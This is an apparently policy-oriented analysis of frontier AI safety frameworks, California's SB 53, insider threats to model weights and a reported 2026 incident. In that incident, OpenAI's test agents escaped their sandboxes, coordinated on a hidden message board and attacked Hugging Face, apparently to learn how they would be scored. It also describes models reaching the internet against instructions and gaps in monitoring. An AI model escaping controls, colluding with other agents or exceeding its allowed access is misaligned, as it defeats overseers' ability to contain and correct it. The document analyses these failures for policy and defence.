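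OpenAI's new framework also mentions only "fatalities" in its harm figure, while SB 53 counts serious injuries along with deaths. An accident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would count under the law. It might still count under OpenAI's document, which presents its figures as examples of severe harm, but it would be better if the wording matched.

### Risks that are named but hardly managed

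OpenAI defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that undermine democracy. But OpenAI sets no tiers for this risk, so no test result would require a safeguard. A company can apparently list a risk because the law requires it without setting a level at which that risk would stop a release. OpenAI's fuller European framework may contain more detail, but the public can't check it.

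The gap on internal use is harder to defend. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's document covers only that example, and only in some cases. If an employee used an unreleased model to help design a pathogen, that would be a risk from internal use even though the model had not circumvented anything. The Preparedness Framework is broader on this point than the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law.

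Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so they might help officials but not customers or outside researchers.

None of these definitions covers everyday harms. If a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 200 lonely people over two years, those would be 200 separate incidents, and the chatbot would probably not have done any of the three things on California's list. Random Lengths News notes that the state deals with such harms through other laws, including ones on companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy and fraud. This division is reasonable, but it means that requiring frameworks by law has not produced the full register of risks that SaferAI's approach calls for.

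### Compliance on paper

Critics can point to these gaps as evidence that legal duties mainly produce documents. OpenAI's better promises may even be the less enforceable ones now. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework", the name OpenAI has given to its governance framework, but the promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework. A court might treat parts of the Preparedness Framework as included, because the governance framework refers readers to it for details of OpenAI's release decisions. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. Still, OpenAI could probably abandon a promise in the Preparedness Framework openly with less legal risk than one in the governance framework.

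Some of the new duties are substantive. OpenAI now has to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that judgement. It also decides every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. This should make it harder for the company to rely on an old test after the model or the way people use it has changed.

The main reply to the charge of empty compliance is to require audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required them from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*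 (2026).

An auditor that depends on the company for work may also be reluctant to criticise it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom's experts want the state to license auditors and would consider letting officials assign them to companies. Assignment seems the better protection, because a licensed auditor could still lose its next contract after a harsh report.

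### Differing rules

Developers also object to following a different law in each state. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules, as The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reported. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill had some thoughtful provisions but set a dangerous precedent by letting states lead instead of Congress. Anthropic supported the bill and also asked for a federal standard.

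This objection is weak when applied to the scope of frameworks. The three states use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that they have in effect created a national standard. The states differ mainly in procedure. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and only Illinois requires audits. A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. OpenAI has already written one public document for both California and the EU, whose requirements differ more than those of any two of these states.

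A federal law could still be better if it were at least as strict as the state laws. All three states let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead if it is substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires that standard to include audits. But the federal government has offered only the voluntary accord. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing either, and his criticism is fair while there is no federal alternative.

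### Slow amendment

The most serious objection is that legislatures act much more slowly than AI develops. In 2024 California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he asked state agencies for proposals on both in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies. Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December, about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI had begun to rewrite its own framework within weeks of the attack.

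SB 53's reporting rules show how quickly a definition can become outdated. Three of its four types of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and most of the attacks of summer 2026 caused none of these. The fourth type, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue at length about whether an agent that escaped from a hacking test fits that description. Newsom's experts recommend widening the categories and cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours.

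California's law requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the relevant one here. New York is better prepared, since its new office must publish a yearly report from 2028 that can recommend changes to any part of the act.

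Laws are slow to change, which also has an advantage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in a single revision, whereas a company that wanted to remove a risk from a law would have to persuade a legislature in public. This protection is limited because companies lobby both before and after a law passes. New York cut the fines in its act before the act took effect. But a bill can also become broader while companies lobby over it. The earlier draft of SB 53 set the harm threshold at more than 100 people, and the final version lowered it to more than 50.

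The law could also set a minimum list of risks, let an agency add to it by regulation, and leave companies free to track more. A developer could then start tracking a new danger without waiting for the legislature, but it could not drop a listed one just because its next model was about to fail the test.

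## Do capability thresholds catch failures of testing, internal use and monitoring?

A company or legislature that writes a list of risks has to decide whether to include only severe capabilities. The events of 2026 help answer this because the three views lead to different predictions. If a few capability thresholds are enough, a model should reach one, and trigger safeguards, before it can do serious damage. People who want developers to manage every serious risk expect badly arranged tests, unmonitored systems and ignored warnings to cause harm that no threshold measures, some of it while the model is still inside the company. People who favour regulation expect companies to leave such gaps open until someone outside can force them to act.

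### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had a program to attack and worked in a separate sandbox, where it was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its customers' models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The main model tested was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that it already sold.

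Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents rarely gave up. They exchanged messages through a software-download service inside OpenAI's network, and from 8 July they also used it to reach the internet.

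OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days, without paying them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent out hundreds of work assignments, and others recruited agents whose budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that might ruin the recruited agents' own tasks. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent.

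From 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on 41 components of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents refused to take part, and one objected to a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access. But once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board quickly joined it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be scored. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

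### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The table follows the warnings, mostly as recorded in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's outage remained unaware of the board |
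| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The download service had failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
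| 19–20 July | A security alert led responders to the tests, and then to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had used | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI was worried about being the victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out.

The entry for 27 June matters most for the argument about scope. The security tool worked and the responders found the right cause, but the run continued for another week, until the service collapsed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, also points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

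OpenAI also had a better tool, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models could reach tools, sensitive systems and networks. A sealed test looked safer than a coding agent with network access, and it would have been if the seal had held. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

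### The threshold had already been crossed

OpenAI released its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The threshold had therefore worked as intended for at least one of the two models in the attack, and people who bought access to Sol got it with extra safeguards.

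Those safeguards appear to have been good. After the incident, OpenAI recreated the test conditions with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. But OpenAI had applied them to the product because of the rating, and the harm arose during a test.

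This is partly a problem with the order of steps in a framework. The company tests the model before rating it and applying safeguards, and it tests a version with few restraints. It therefore handles the model in its most dangerous form when it knows least about it. This hardly matters for a model that only answers questions, since only the tester sees a bad answer about pathogens. But an agent that can act on computer systems may do harm during the test itself.

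The scores also didn't measure what agents could do together. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can complete its own task, but in July hundreds of agents pooled what they had learned. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A developer could measure every agent accurately and still underestimate what the group can do.

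Nobody died in the incident, and the damage fell far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. But the damage was small largely because of what the agents happened to be looking for, so its size is not a reassuring defence of the framework's scope. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

### Models that only staff can use

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, it also disclosed problems with another unreleased model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had built this model to work on one task for a long time, and a limited group inside the company was using it. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a piece of work from start to finish, and then restored limited access.

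Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an OpenAI model that got onto the internet and posted its benchmark results publicly on GitHub, though OpenAI had told it to keep them private. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were never passengers.

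Internal deployment can expose a company to more risk than a release does, because staff need the model to work on real systems. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI's employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. Models also help to build their successors, and Transformer describes how a model could quietly damage that work by changing a few numbers or hiding an inconvenient result. Researchers would find this hard to catch because they don't know the results of their experiments in advance.

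OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both cover some internal models, but only after someone decides that a model is advanced or risky enough. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was still in training and testing, and it is unclear whether anyone would have called that a deployment.

A longer list of risks would not have solved this by itself. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, defines loss of control to include "evading the controls of a model developer or user", which describes the events of July very well. OpenAI also wrote there that it might assess risks during development. The company had thus publicly named the danger about six weeks before the attack, but still did not run its best monitors on the tests.

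The law did not close the gap either, although the rules on internal use in California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. Those rules also cover how large developers review the adequacy of their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. But Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that nothing in the state laws requires those practices to meet a minimum standard. A developer could therefore comply by honestly describing weak monitoring.

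### What caused each failure

After its troubles in July, OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. IT之家 reported that a research model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get around the barrier between it and the internet. The model gained only limited access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

Other disclosures of misbehaving models followed the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* briefly mentions one, the hacking of an Australian government website. Its cause isn't known, so the table below leaves it out and covers five failures at OpenAI. The table can't show how often other developers' failures happen for the same reasons, and its four causes are not OpenAI's own categories.

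| Failure | Unmeasured capability or behaviour | Configuration or design error | Missing monitoring | Outside party's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, May to early July | Partly: cooperation without permission | Yes: agents in separate sandboxes shared a service and a login | Partly: staff saw warnings but let the work continue | Partly: unknown flaws in a supplier's software |
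| Attack on Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Partly: what a large group could do | Yes: the shared service still gave a route out | Yes | Partly: flaws at the supplier and at Hugging Face, and passwords or keys that users had exposed |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster, 19 July | Partly | Yes: a publicly known flaw, and material left over from the earlier intrusion | Partly: an alert came only after ten days of related activity | Partly: flaws in the same supplier's software |
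| Long-running model in internal use | Yes: tests had missed the behaviour | Unclear | Yes: OpenAI added whole-task monitoring afterwards | No sign of one |
| Internet access during training, 20 September | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No sign of one |

The outside mistakes were real but explain little. In ExploitGym, a model's task is to find flaws in other people's software, so a developer running such a test has to assume that the model will find some in the test equipment too. Configuration errors appear in four of the five rows, and no capability test score would have revealed them.

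Capability still matters in every row. A weak model in the same badly sealed sandbox would have tried a few things and failed, much as an agent did on 8 May when it first tried to reach the internet through the download service. Less than three weeks later, other agents succeeded, partly by using information from the message board. OpenAI's equipment became unsafe as its models improved, even where nobody had changed a setting.

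### Pauses and new rules

After discovering the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every run involving the family of research models responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

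The most useful change may be OpenAI's new rule that teams are expected to pause work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. OpenAI's new monitors send these alerts to its safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. On 27 June, the responders had established that the alert was real, but the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, a severe alert of that kind should have stopped it.

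OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model of Sol's ability or above can use tools. By November it had also built a "Control Room", which can cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家. Research teams do not each have to build their own off switch for it to work. Nobody gave an order to stop on 27 June, so the Control Room would not have helped then.

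On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document, and that the new version should reflect the environments models operate in as well as their capabilities. As of 4 December 2026 it did not appear to have published a successor. It still used the old scale when it rated GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, as CNA reported.

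OpenAI has published parts of a broader approach in the meantime. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. On 18 November OpenAI set out a scheme with three stages:

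- During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, so that bad behaviour has little to act on.
- In internal deployment, staff need the model to reach real systems, so OpenAI tests its alignment and watches it closely.
- In external deployment, the company also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of users.

This scheme starts from where a model is and what it can access, rather than from its capabilities as the Preparedness Framework does. It therefore covers research models that nobody has rated yet, whereas it was unclear whether the framework did. Its weakness is that OpenAI has described it in a blog post, not in its official framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its official framework, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have to publish one if it dropped a stage of this scheme.

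Outside scrutiny is growing too. In the week that California sued OpenAI over these and other incidents, the company announced agreements with four independent evaluators. ITPro reported that METR would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The July investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

### Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that thresholds can work. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after experts had watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

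Read strictly, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development only once a model has reached Critical, and the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI therefore acted about three and a half weeks before it had to. But it never announced a complete halt. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the rating.

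Whether that satisfied the rule depends on the word "specified". OpenAI had listed its main controls on 7 August, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights, so it could say that the safeguards were specified from the first day. A stricter reading would require the safeguards to be in operation, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. The rule as written seems to favour OpenAI, but it is a weak rule if a company can meet it with a good plan before the safeguards are operating.

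OpenAI also used a single post to announce the Critical rating and its belief that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so outsiders never saw a period in which the company acknowledged that the model was Critical and its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. In a simulated test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test, and decided when to announce the rating.

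It is also hard to know how much of this care resulted from the threshold. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack alone might have been enough. Astra took no part in that attack. However, a different research model from the same family took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access. This serious incident happened more than two weeks before OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical, and so before the threshold brought in any special protection.

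### A narrow list, or a late response?

A charitable interpretation is that OpenAI tracked the right danger but was slow to act on it. It had tracked cybersecurity since 2023 and had rated Sol High. It already had the monitors, and it believes the system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff had also seen warnings in May and June. If all this is true, OpenAI needed to use its existing tools everywhere and act on the warnings it received, and a longer list of risks would have helped little.

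Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI improved its monitors using the kinds of behaviour that its investigation had found, so they were likely to do well on this incident. No outside reviewer had checked the claim when the company made it. OpenAI's August posts also describe a mistaken judgement about which work most needed monitoring, rather than a broken rule in the Preparedness Framework. It is difficult to call this late execution of the framework if the framework did not require anyone to monitor the tests.

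Even if every employee had followed the Preparedness Framework perfectly in June, the agents would probably still have reached Hugging Face. Sol would still have had its High rating, customers would still have had their safeguards, and the testers would still have switched those safeguards off to get an accurate score. Suppose OpenAI had also had a rule that nobody may start a hacking test until an independent team has tried to break out of the sandbox and someone is watching the agents. The team might have missed the unknown flaws in the download service, but the monitors would have had a good chance of catching the agents when they used those flaws.

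The narrow scope therefore looks like a real cause of the failures in testing and monitoring. It is less clearly a cause of the decision on 27 June, because an employee of a company with a complete list of risks could still look at a serious alert on a Saturday and let the run continue. People who want broader risk management would say that their approach includes training, clear responsibility and a culture in which stopping is normal. They are right that these would have helped, but they can't point to a document that would have guaranteed that someone stopped the run.

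OpenAI's new rules apply to tests and training as well as to released products, but how much OpenAI monitors a model still depends on its capability. That seems sensible, since reading every step of every small experiment would take a lot of work and catch very little. A familiar weakness remains, because the duty to monitor begins at Sol's level of capability. OpenAI therefore has to estimate a new model's capability before testing it, and in July its estimate was too low.

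## Are employees, contractors and access rights covered?

The rules OpenAI introduced after July 2026 mostly concern what its models can access. People who work at an AI company often have wider permissions than its models and can do serious damage in at least three ways.

To copy the model weights, an insider needs permission to read the files and a way to get them out of the company. Large files take longer to move, which gives the company more time to detect the copying. If a model took up two terabytes and the company's network let only one gigabyte an hour leave, copying it would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

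An insider can also misuse a model at work without stealing its weights. Companies often keep versions with fewer safeguards than the ones customers get, as OpenAI did for its hacking tests. An employee could ask one of these for help with malware, and the only trace might be a record of the conversation, if the company keeps one.

An insider can also alter the model or its protections. An engineer who can edit training data or a safety filter's code could weaken the model's refusals, or plant a secret phrase that switches them off. Unlike theft, which leaves the company's own copy intact, tampering may affect every customer before anyone discovers it.

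### How a threshold brings in insiders

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses insiders through its security requirements and does not track theft by employees as a separate risk. Any model that reaches the High capability threshold, in biology for example, must have security controls that meet the standard in Appendix C.3. OpenAI designed those controls to protect against "external and internal adversaries", so they must also guard against employees who might steal the model.

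The standard requires OpenAI to analyse threats from inside as well as outside, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and review that access regularly. Staff must log in with more than one proof of identity, and security staff must watch for incidents around the clock. Outside auditors regularly check the controls.

The engineer in the opening example kept her permission to read the weights after she moved to another project. At a company that followed this standard, an access review should have removed the permission, and someone on duty should have seen the file transfer. It is less certain that she would have needed a colleague's approval, because OpenAI writes only that access to models "may require additional approvals". OpenAI also calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, but that would not cover copying a file.

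The standard gives less protection against an employee who misuses a model inside the company. In biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring of users, only before external deployment. In cybersecurity, it adds safeguards for large-scale internal use, but these are meant to protect against a misaligned model. An employee who asked an unreleased model for help with a pathogen would therefore face only the access controls and whatever refusals that version had.

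The most useful rule against tampering requires staff to get approval for changes, record them and be able to reverse them. It applies to "systems, applications, and infrastructure", but it is unclear whether that includes a contractor's edit to a set of training examples.

The phrase "internal adversaries" is also vague, since it could mean a bored intern or a systems administrator working for a foreign intelligence service. The administrator is far harder to stop, and OpenAI doesn't specify which of them it must be able to stop to meet its standard.

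### RAND's five levels

RAND's security scale, published in 2024, avoids this vagueness by ranking attackers. Each level includes the attackers from the levels below it, and several developers use the scale as a common reference.

| RAND level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | Who recommends it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | Google, in an enhanced version, for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
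| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google, for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | Google, for models that could replace its AI research teams; Anthropic, to the whole industry, for novel weapons |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states | – |

RAND first expects a company to withstand its own staff at level 3 of its scale. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, Google recommends an enhanced level 2, which partly makes up for the lower level because it may include insider-risk teams. OpenAI aligns its standard with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and gives it no RAND level, so outsiders can't place it on the scale.

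### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's security standard for the third of its AI safety levels (ASL-3) originally covered threats from the company's own employees unless a state had recruited them. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded insiders whom a state had compromised and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process model weights. About a week later, Anthropic first applied the standard, to its model Claude Opus 4.

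The exception is defensible because engineers can't train or run a model without using systems that hold its weights, and stopping a patient, skilled engineer from stealing them might require so much isolation that research would slow badly. A company that promised to stop such people might not be able to keep its promise. Still, the exception covers the people who would find theft easiest. Anthropic did restrict them somewhat by requiring two people to authorise access to weights and by limiting how fast data could leave its network.

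Under its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep and search development logs, which is a real improvement because the logs could reveal tampering as well as theft. But Anthropic's promise not to weaken its current protections for weapons does not cover the excluded insiders. Anthropic recommends RAND's level 4 to the industry for novel weapons, and a company at that level would have to be able to stop those insiders.

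### The safeguards on paper

Appendix 4 of the European Union's Code of Practice gives the most detailed official list of security measures for AI models. It covers unreleased weights, the interfaces staff use to access them, insider threats, and testing whether the security works. Signatories should run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or could reasonably get it, and should train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

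OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's own measures under almost the same headings. The table lists the main measures, with an assessment of where each is likely to fail.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's description | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Covers employees and contractors, who also get regular training | People can fall into debt or come under pressure years after they were hired |
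| Limited permissions | Only authorised staff can reach unreleased model parameters through an interface, and OpenAI reviews their access regularly | Somebody still has to remove the permissions that people no longer need |
| Approval by several people | An example of a control on access to weights | Busy colleagues may approve requests out of habit |
| Logging | Detailed logs for weights; the granting of interface access "may be monitored and logged" | A log helps only if someone reads it |
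| Anomaly detection | Internal monitoring for unusual activity | A careful thief can make the copying look like ordinary work |

The weaknesses differ, which is a good reason to use all five. A bribed engineer may have passed screening three years earlier but still need a second person to open the weights.

### What outsiders can verify

OpenAI reports two kinds of independent check, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an accredited body has examined how the company manages information security. Both are useful, but neither was designed to test whether a single determined engineer could take the model weights, which is the most important concern here.

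In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of its security findings and of key figures from its audits. Outsiders can check whether these summaries appear, but usually not whether the company revokes old permissions or how long alerts go unread.

A developer has good reason to keep the details of its staff monitoring secret, but other facts would help a thief very little. It could publish roughly how many people have standing access to its best model's weights, whether any one of them can export the weights alone, and how many access reviews it finished on time. It could give the more sensitive details to an outside auditor, who could publish a verdict.

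The law doesn't fill this gap. Under SB 53, a developer must report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury.

### Known and alleged cases

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. He had legitimate access to confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors alleged he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in China. According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, an intern used Ding's identity card while Ding was in China to make it seem he was at the office.

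A jury found that Ding had stolen more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, including designs for Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported in January. It convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient.

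Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him in October.

No capability threshold would have helped Google, because Ding took computer designs, and no model test can measure how much those are worth to a competitor. Screening probably wouldn't have stopped him either, since his reported talks with a Chinese start-up began about three years after Google hired him. Anomaly detection had the best chance of stopping him, because he sent confidential files to a personal account for almost a year.

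xAI has made a similar accusation in a civil suit. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A complaint gives only one side, so the suit is better evidence of what developers fear than of what happened.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI says the device was in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI said the employee had planted it a few days before the company identified him, according to Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had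 improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The charge is still an allegation. If it is true, the employee avoided every control on files and passwords, because people say things in meetings that they would never put on an open server. OpenAI responded much faster than Google had. It found the device within days, and it says it used its own models to trace the device's origin.

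None of this shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The material prosecutors described in Ding's case concerned hardware and the software that runs it. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice that its weights have been copied and has little reason to announce it. The clearest confirmed intrusion into a frontier developer's own systems in 2026 came in July, when AI agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster.

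### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Security teams investigate suspected leaks involving safety researchers with much the same tools they use on suspected spies. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after such an investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

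The dispute began over model design. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to adopt designs that would hide the written reasoning OpenAI's monitors rely on. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company began looking for a leak.

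*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the attack. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

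They say the company gave them different reasons, none in writing:

- Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says it told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He says he removed those secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and had permission to discuss it.
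- Wang says it told her she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They believe OpenAI dismissed them because of their work on safety.

OpenAI rejects this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the full statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They added that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the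 dismissals.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the researchers' own privacy. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had dismissed people for their criticism would have strong incentives not to admit it. The statement therefore does little to help the remaining staff judge whether they can speak safely.

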